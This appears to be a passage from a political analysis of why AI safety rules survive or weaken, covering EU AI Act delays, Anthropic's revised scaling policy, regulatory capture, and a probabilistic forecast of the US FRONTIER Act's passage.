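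Airlines that had rebuilt their networks for a competitive market would have lost money if the old rules had returned, whereas farmers lost nothing by accepting subsidies again. Even so, Orden (2007) notes in *Farm Policy Reform in the United States* that farmers kept much of their new freedom to decide what to plant, which was the part of the reform they had reason to defend.

Other differences may also have mattered. The farm law ran only until 2002, so Congress had to write a new one while prices were low. The six cases can't show how well the theory predicts outcomes, because a researcher chose them after knowing how they ended. Landy and Levin report that Peter Schuck, who wrote the last chapter of their book, doubted any general formula could predict the outcome because the book's cases varied so much.

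The theory suggests that AI safety measures might last longer if developers pay most of the cost early. Suppose two laws would each cost a developer $50 million over five years. One requires it to build a testing centre for $45 million and spend $1 million a year running it, while the other requires it to pay $10 million a year for outside audits. Before either law passes, the developer has the same reason to fight both. After the first year, repealing the audit law would save it $40 million, but repealing the testing law would save only $4 million.

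### Delay in Europe and Colorado

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, with strict duties for "high-risk" uses such as screening job applicants. The European Parliament later added duties for companies that supply general-purpose models. In November 2023, shortly before the final negotiations, France, Germany and Italy wrote a joint paper, reported by Reuters, calling for codes of conduct for these models instead of binding rules. France and Germany each had a developer they hoped would succeed, Mistral and Aleph Alpha respectively, and a former French digital minister was advising Mistral. The negotiators kept the binding duties and made them stricter for the most powerful models.

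The Act became law in August 2024, and companies began to press for more time. In July 2025 the leaders of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year delay to the duties on high-risk uses and general-purpose models. The Commission said there would be no pause, but four months later it proposed delaying the high-risk duties in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), six days before the first high-risk duties were due to start.

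| High-risk duties | Original start | New start | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses such as hiring and credit scoring | August 2026 | December 2027 | 16 months |
| AI in regulated products such as toys and lifts | August 2027 | August 2028 | 12 months |

The Commission's practical reason was that technical standards were not ready. Europe's standards bodies had missed the Commission's April 2025 deadline for writing them. The law presumes that a company following the standards complies with the duties they cover. Without them, each company would have had to work out for itself what counts as adequate human oversight, for example.

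The Omnibus supports this explanation. It postponed the duties that depended on the missing standards, but gave no similar delay to developers of general-purpose models, who already had a code of practice to follow. If lobbying alone had decided the matter, the companies would probably have won both requests.

However, the standards were already late when the Commission rejected a pause in July 2025, so their lateness can't fully explain why it changed its position. The change was less abrupt than it looks, because Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, had said in June that she would not rule out postponing parts of the Act. But pressure from companies and the US government continued through the autumn. Company staff also help write the standards, so the delay was not wholly independent of the industry.

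The missing standards probably justified some delay, and lobbying may have made it longer. The Commission first proposed starting the duties soon after the standards were ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest dates. The final law made those the start dates, which gave companies certainty but means the duties will not start sooner even if the standards are ready early. If companies ask for another delay once they have the standards, the lack of standards was not their main objection.

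Reopening a law can also strengthen it. The Omnibus added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from December 2026.

Colorado's AI law had a similar start. It passed in May 2024 to prevent discrimination by AI systems that make important decisions about people, and was due to take effect in February 2026. Governor Jared Polis signed it but asked legislators to revise it before then. In August 2025, after talks broke down over how developers and the businesses using their systems should share liability, legislators postponed the law to June 2026. It had not yet protected anyone or brought business to any auditor, so it had gained few new defenders. The delay also gave its opponents another full legislative session to change it.

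### When a company changes its own rule

A company can weaken a voluntary rule without a legislature's approval. In 2023 Anthropic adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy and pledged in it to pause developing more powerful models if its safeguards were inadequate. It dropped the pledge in a new version in February 2026. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026) and Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported.

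Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped and others did not, the least careful would set the pace. It also said that one company could not provide some of the strongest safeguards alone. It replaced the pledge with a promise to publish safety plans and regular reports on its models' risks.

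Critics saw the company as abandoning a promise when it became expensive to keep. Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, told Time he was concerned that danger could now grow gradually without any single moment setting off an alarm.

Both readings fit the decision. Anthropic's reason is a free-riding argument. Four months later, its chief executive called for a government power to block dangerous releases, which is consistent with that argument because the power would bind rivals too. But in a race, several developers are likely to be close together, which is when a developer would lose most by pausing and when a pause may be most needed. A pledge that lapses in those conditions offers little protection.

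The old pledge also had no court to enforce it, and employees with shares stood to gain from dropping it. California's SB 53 changes this slightly by requiring the largest developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. They can still weaken those frameworks, but they must publicly explain any important change within 30 days.

### Who informs the regulators

Regulators depend on companies for much of what they know about AI, which makes regulatory capture a risk. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy about how the industry gains influence. The table lists the channels the experts mentioned most.

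| Channel | How it works | Interviews that mentioned it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Companies steer which problems officials work on | 15 |
| Advocacy | They lobby for or against particular rules | 13 |
| Academic influence | They fund or direct research | 10 |
| Information management | They control what officials learn about AI | 9 |
| Status | Officials defer to people they admire | 7 |
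| Media | Companies shape news coverage | 7 |

The 17 experts worried mostly that regulatory capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that favoured some goals too much. Their answers show where to look for influence, but there are too few of them to tell how often each channel changes a rule.

If companies captured regulators by flooding them with technical evidence, their formal submissions should contain a lot of it. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on 2,664 public comments in 40 US federal consultations related to AI. The study excluded comments shorter than two pages and used language models to find the sources each comment cited.

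Businesses cited fewer sources in their comments than universities and civil society groups did. In a comment of typical length, a business cited about four sources, a trade association about seven, and a university or civil society group between nine and ten. Universities cited roughly eight times as many research articles as businesses did. About half of business comments cited the company's own work, but this was not unusual. Of all such self-citations, 55 per cent came from 38 organisations, and 13 of those organisations were civil society groups.

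Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone offer little support for the idea of capture through information. But they counted citations, and a developer that describes unpublished tests of its own model may cite nothing and still tell the regulator something that nobody else knows. They also didn't measure whether the comments changed any rule. They cite earlier research in which businesses had disproportionate influence on final rules, so companies may get their way with fewer citations. An analyst looking for capture should therefore also check whom officials meet and where they worked before and after government.

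### Making a measure last

**Starting some of the benefits early can help protect a measure.** Medicare was running within a year of its passage and soon had millions of defenders. Social Security began collecting taxes in 1937 but was not due to pay pensions until 1942, and Congress had to bring the payments forward to 1940 to restore its popularity. The benefits of AI safety rules are harder to see, but a regulator could publish incident reports from the first year. Starting early leaves less time to prepare, and an early failure would help the law's opponents.

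**Creating parties that would lose from repeal can help protect a measure.** An audit law gives auditing firms a reason to defend it, and a rule that requires companies to invest in testing does the same for those companies. But auditors may go on defending audits that no longer reduce any risk. Replacing old institutions can also help. *How to sustain reforms* (Kelman, 2008) reports that the 1990s reform of US government purchasing won new supporters among technology suppliers, but Patashnik still doubted that the reform would last, because the old interest groups remained.

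**One way to protect a measure is to protect its regulator's budget.** Dodd-Frank created a consumer protection bureau that gets its money from the Federal Reserve, so Congress can't cut its funding through the annual budget. This makes the bureau less accountable to elected politicians. The protection is also incomplete, since in 2025 President Trump's acting director told the staff to stop most of their work.

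**Writing the important details into the law**, such as thresholds and deadlines, leaves lobbyists less to gain from the agency that enforces them. But a threshold that only the legislature can update may soon be out of date. Leaving the details to an agency doesn't always solve this. Dickinson warns of "ossification", in which procedures for changing rules become so slow and legally risky that agencies stop updating them and rely on informal guidance, which is harder for the public to scrutinise.

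**One way to protect a measure is to make inaction favour it.** The 2010 US health-care law created a board whose cost-saving recommendations would take effect unless Congress passed an alternative. Opponents called it a rationing board, and Congress abolished it in 2018 before it had any members. Such a default gives little protection to a body that nobody wants to defend, and it can also keep a bad decision in force.

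**Votes from both parties can help protect a law.** Patashnik and Zelizer cite research showing that Congress is more likely to amend a law later if many members voted against it. But winning extra votes usually requires concessions, which can weaken a law so much that its opponents no longer need to attack it.

**A law can have a scheduled review without an expiry date.** A law that will probably need changes should have a set date for considering them, but an expiry date like the farm law's lets opponents end the law by blocking a replacement. Without an expiry date, the law stays in force unless legislators act to change or end it. The drawback is that a rule may survive for years after it stops being useful.

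## A worked forecast for the US federal frontier AI bill

Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026, after Congress had twice declined to override state AI laws.

### From a moratorium to a bill

The first attempt was a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the Senate removed from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025. Tech Times reported that a second attempt, through the annual defence bill, also failed. The 99–1 vote is a poor guide to how senators would treat the FRONTIER Act, because the ban offered no federal rules to replace the state ones. Some senators may also have joined the winning side once the result was clear.

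President Trump then tried to act without Congress. An executive order can't override a state law, so his December 2025 order told the Commerce Department to withhold part of a $42.5 billion broadband programme from states whose AI laws it considered onerous. Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue, and by June the effort had stalled in the courts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

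On 4 June 2026 Obernolte and Trahan published a 269-page discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Besides the audits and the three-year freeze on state laws, it covered school curricula, research funding and workforce programmes, so as many as eight House committees could have claimed part of it. The sponsors split it up (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The House Science Committee approved 11 of the resulting bills in July, and the safety rules became the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). The House sent the Act to only two committees (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026), so splitting the draft removed several potential veto players.

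The Act therefore replaces one part of the draft and changes that part substantially. Some news reports in September still described the three-year freeze as part of the new package, but the Act's override of state laws has no end date.

Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that Trahan may go ahead with her November rewrite without Obernolte. The latest text available in full is still the July version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

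| | June draft | FRONTIER Act (July) | Reported rewrite (November) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must publish a safety plan | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Not reported |
| Outside audits | Every six months | Every year, plus assessments at least every six months for the very largest | Adds audits of AI systems that help build new models |
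| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Expanded |
| Maximum fine | $1 million a day | $1 million a day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order | Not reported |
| State laws | No new laws on how companies build models | No new duties on three subjects | Overrides only weaker laws |
| Expiry | After three years | None | Not reported |

### What the Act would do

Any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations would have to publish a report on the model before releasing it and report serious incidents. A "large" developer would also have to follow a published safety plan and pay an outside auditor to check each year that it does. A "very large" developer is one with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. It would have to hire an organisation licensed by the Commerce Department to judge whether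 the plan is good enough. This test is more demanding than the one in Illinois, where the auditor only checks whether the company has complied with the law.

The duty to hire a licensed organisation starts a year after the department first licenses one with room for a client. If the department never does, the duty never starts. The Act authorises no money for the work, whereas the June draft authorised $100 million a year. A company that lost the vote in Congress could still benefit by lobbying for a slow and poorly funded licensing office.

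Officials could raise the Act's thresholds but could not lower them to account for better training methods. A developer with little revenue would avoid the audits.

The secretary of commerce could also issue an emergency order suspending a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last 45 days, and the developer could challenge it in court only on constitutional grounds until the secretary issued a final order. Final orders would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew them. A developer whose only model earned $20 billion a year would lose about $2.5 billion in sales during a 45-day suspension, more than it would spend on 120 years of audits at $20 million a year.

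The states would lose control of three subjects: what developers disclose about catastrophic risk, who audits them, and which incidents they report. The Act bars states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" in these areas. California could argue that this doesn't cover the duties it already imposes, because they are not new. The list doesn't mention lawsuits or bans on dangerous releases, so a state could apparently still pass a release ban like the one in SB 1047.

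### Who gains and who loses

| Provision | Likely to gain | Likely to lose |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plans and incident reports | The Commerce Department | Developers that publish little now |
| Audits and assessments | Auditors | Large developers, and the very largest most |
| Emergency orders | The secretary of commerce | Developers; the president |
| Override of state laws | Developers facing several state laws | State legislatures, mainly in California, New York and Illinois |
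| Lawsuits by state attorneys general | Attorneys general in states with no AI law | Developers |

Under the Act, licensed assessment organisations would gain both auditing fees and protection from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed. People injured by the model would therefore lose a possible source of damages.

The president would also give up some power, which is easy to overlook. The Act makes emergency orders the only way for anyone in the federal government, including the president, to restrict a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. Trump appoints the secretary of commerce, so he would keep a lot of influence, but by signing the Act he would give up the option of acting by other means.

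State attorneys general fare better under the Act than state legislators. An attorney general who opts in would receive developers' reports and could sue for fines of up to $1 million a day. That power would be new in states with no AI law, but in California it would partly replace the power to enforce SB 53. A state also couldn't start a case over a violation while the federal attorney general is already suing over it, so a federal attorney general who wanted to protect a company could block state suits by filing a weak case first.

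In November, Democrats won attorney general offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas, so more of the people able to sue under the clause would now be Democrats. This gives Republicans more reason to remove the clause than they had in July.

### Testing the method on the June draft

One way to check the method is to apply it to the June draft and compare the forecast with what happened. This is too easy in one respect, because the reactions are already known.

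| Group | What the method predicts | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| State lawmakers | Opposition, since they would lose authority | 203 signed a letter against the freeze |
| Software trade associations | Support, since most members would gain a single standard without paying for audits | Two large associations supported it |
| Groups representing AI developers | Unclear, since developers would gain the freeze but pay for audits | Some industry groups opposed it |
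| Unions | Little opposition, since states could keep their labour laws | The AFL-CIO criticised it |
| Safety groups | Support, since no federal audits existed | At least one said it did too little |
| House Democrats' AI commission | No prediction | It opposed the draft within hours |

The method gets two of the six right. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council among the draft's supporters, and the AFL-CIO and the consumer groups Public Citizen and Public Knowledge among its early critics. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports opposition from industry, labour and civil society groups. The safety group's complaint appears in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

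The wrong predictions about unions and safety groups probably have the same cause. The method compared the draft with existing law, but these groups may have compared it with the law they hoped to get later. A safety group that expects a stricter bill next year loses by accepting a weak one now, even if it improves on existing law.

The House Democrats' commission had a similar reason to wait, with an election five months away. It may also have resented the competition. Ted Lieu, one of its leaders, had run an AI task force with Obernolte, and DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that Trahan had also served on it. But the commission's co-chairs said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". An analyst who listed everyone hoping to write the federal AI law would have been more likely to predict this reaction.

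The forecast below therefore uses a different baseline for each party, which is what that party could reasonably expect if the bill failed.

### Counting the votes

H.R. 9925 will expire on 3 January 2027 unless it becomes law first. Republicans control both chambers until then. Obernolte told an industry conference in September that he hoped for a committee hearing in November and a full House vote in December. But Trahan has little reason to hurry, because she can expect a better deal in January.

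As of 1 December, Democrats had won 56 Senate seats to the Republicans' 44, and at least 259 House seats to 173, which leaves three House seats unaccounted for. The table assumes that every member votes and every Democrat votes yes.

| Step | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | At least 259 | None |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | At least 259 | 28 to 31 |
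| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

In the House, Democrats could lose the votes of 41 of their own members and still pass a bill. But Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker, and the Democrats who will chair the committees could still block it. Some incoming committee leaders were already lobbying against a special panel on AI, so a dispute over jurisdiction could delay Trahan's bill even if nobody objected to its contents.

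The bill will be harder to pass in the Senate, where three of the 44 Republicans could defect and the rest could still block it. Public opinion gives some of them a reason to support regulation, since 53 per cent of Republicans in an Annenberg survey cited by Hendrix said the government had done too little to regulate AI. But this result doesn't show whether voters want the federal government or the states to do it.

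Trump's position matters even before a bill reaches him, because a Republican senator takes a risk by voting for something the president has promised to veto. Trump wants to override state laws, and he has encouraged AI companies to police themselves. The July version would override state laws but also impose binding federal rules. Trahan's rewrite would override much less state law. *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) notes that Trump has endorsed Obernolte several times. Obernolte could help persuade the White House, so the bill would lose more than his vote if he stopped supporting it.

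### Who would oppose each version

The rewrite could turn a developer from a supporter into an opponent without adding anything to its federal duties. Suppose the federal rules cost a developer $60 million a year and each state law costs $20 million:

- No federal law, with five state laws: 5 × $20 million = $100 million
- FRONTIER Act, which overrides all five: $60 million
- Rewrite, which leaves three stricter state laws in force: $60 million + 3 × $20 million = $120 million

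The developer would pay up to $40 million a year to get the July version and up to $20 million a year to stop the rewrite. State legislators oppose the July version and favor the rewrite, because the rewrite would let them keep writing stricter laws.

All percentages in the rest of this section are the author's estimates, based on information up to 1 December 2026. The first set gives the chance that each party would publicly oppose a bill like each version if a House committee scheduled a vote on it in 2027 or 2028.

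| Party | July version | Rewrite | Likely channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 100 state lawmakers in a joint letter | 90% | 10% | Their states' members of Congress |
| AFL-CIO | 70% | 15% | Democrats on the committee |
| Business Software Alliance or Information Technology Industry Council | 15% | 70% | Republican senators |
| OpenAI, Google or Meta (at least one) | 20% | 50% | Trade associations and private requests for amendments |
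| The White House | 35% | 75% | A threat to veto the bill |

The figure for the AFL-CIO is 70 per cent because the federation opposed the June draft and can expect more from a Democratic Congress. It would be lower if it were based only on what workers would lose, since neither version of the bill takes away state labour laws.

Individual companies are less likely than their trade associations to oppose the rewrite in public. OpenAI called for mandatory federal rules in September, so open opposition would embarrass it. It could instead support "a strong national standard" while an association asks senators to restore the full override. An analyst should therefore read the associations' letters as well as the companies' statements.

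The permanent override of state laws is the July provision most likely to be dropped. Trahan is already removing it, and November's elections gave Democrats full control of six more state governments, which are unlikely to give up their power willingly. Those Democratic gains will also make developers want an override more than before, which gives them something to bargain for.

The new audit duty for AI systems that help to build other models is probably the most vulnerable provision in the rewritten bill. Using AI to build models is among developers' most secret work, and the duty was not part of the deal that three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored in July. There is a 60 per cent chance that a final law would leave the duty out or reduce it to a disclosure requirement. There is a 40 per cent chance that it would drop lawsuits by state attorneys general, and a 30 per cent chance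 that it would drop emergency orders.

Ordinary audits look safer, even though California's legislators cut them from SB 53. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents much of Silicon Valley, told the September conference that both large developers and safety advocates already supported third-party auditing. There is only weak evidence that the sponsors have won over critics. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from the office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, quotes Democrat Scott Peters as saying that advice from researchers and civil society groups had improved the June draft, but Peters was already a supporter.

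### The chance that it becomes law

There is about a 1 per cent chance that H.R. 9925 becomes law before it expires. The more interesting question is whether the next Congress, which ends on 3 January 2029, will enact any law that makes frontier developers publish safety plans and hire outside auditors. That depends on three steps:

- The House passes such a bill: 65 per cent
- The Senate passes it too, if the House does: 35 per cent
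- It becomes law, if both chambers pass it: 75 per cent

0.65 × 0.35 × 0.75 = 0.17, or 17 per cent

The first figure is no higher because AP found no consensus among Democrats in early December on what an AI bill should contain, and because the committees may spend months investigating Nvidia and the AI companies. The second is low because at least four Republicans would have to accept new federal duties. The third is higher than the president's dislike of regulation might suggest, because a bill that had won over four Republican senators would probably already have changed to suit him.

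If a law does pass, its treatment of the states is uncertain:

| Treatment of state laws on the three subjects | Chance if a law passes | Chance overall |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent override | 20% | 3% |
| Override with an expiry date | 35% | 6% |
| Override of weaker laws only | 35% | 6% |
| No override | 10% | 2% |

An expiry date could be a workable compromise, because sponsors from both parties accepted one in June. Companies would get a few years under a single set of rules, and state legislators would get their power back unless Congress voted to renew the override. Trahan's approach is about as likely, but it would require Republicans to give up most of what they wanted from the bill.

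These estimates should change if any of the following happens:

| Event | House passes | Senate passes, if the House does | Becomes law, if both do | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of these | 65% | 35% | 75% | 17% |
| Obernolte supports the rewrite | 75% | 45% | 80% | 27% |
| Trump says he would sign a bill that overrides only weaker laws | 70% | 60% | 90% | 38% |
| Trump promises to veto anything without a full override | 60% | 20% | 50% | 6% |
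| Democrats abolish the 60-vote rule | 70% | 75% | 45% | 24% |

Abolishing the 60-vote rule would let Democrats pass the bill without any Republicans, but they would be more likely to pass one that Trump would veto, and they would still need 11 Republican senators to override the veto.

A disaster that killed people would raise all three figures, and would raise them more if the Act's rules could plausibly have prevented it. A court decision striking down California's or New York's law could lower the figures, because developers would have less need for a federal law to protect them from the states.

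### How to score the forecast

The first scoring date is 3 January 2027, when H.R. 9925 will have either become law or expired. The main forecast should be scored on 3 January 2029. A law counts if it binds companies that train models above some level of computing power and requires both a published safety plan and an outside audit, even if Congress passes it as part of a defence or budget bill. A voluntary accord or executive order does not count. If a law's treatment of states varies by subject, the score should be based on how it treats them on audits.

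The Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy, is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't. Lower is better:

- No law passes: (0.17 − 0)² = 0.03
- A law passes: (0.17 − 1)² = 0.69
- A forecast of 50 per cent, either way: 0.25

A good score on the main question would prove little, since somebody who assumes that Congress never passes anything would score even better if no law passes. The ten predictions about opposition are a fairer test. The scorer should count a party as opposed if, before the House committee votes, it publicly says that it opposes the bill or will oppose it unless Congress amends it. The scorer should drop predictions about any version that is never scheduled for a committee vote.

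The forecaster should then compare the ten scores with those of a simpler forecast, in which each party responds to both versions as it did to the June draft. Under that assumption, the AFL-CIO would oppose the rewrite and the software associations would support it. If the simpler forecast scores as well as the detailed one, tracing each party's gains and losses was not worth the effort for this bill.
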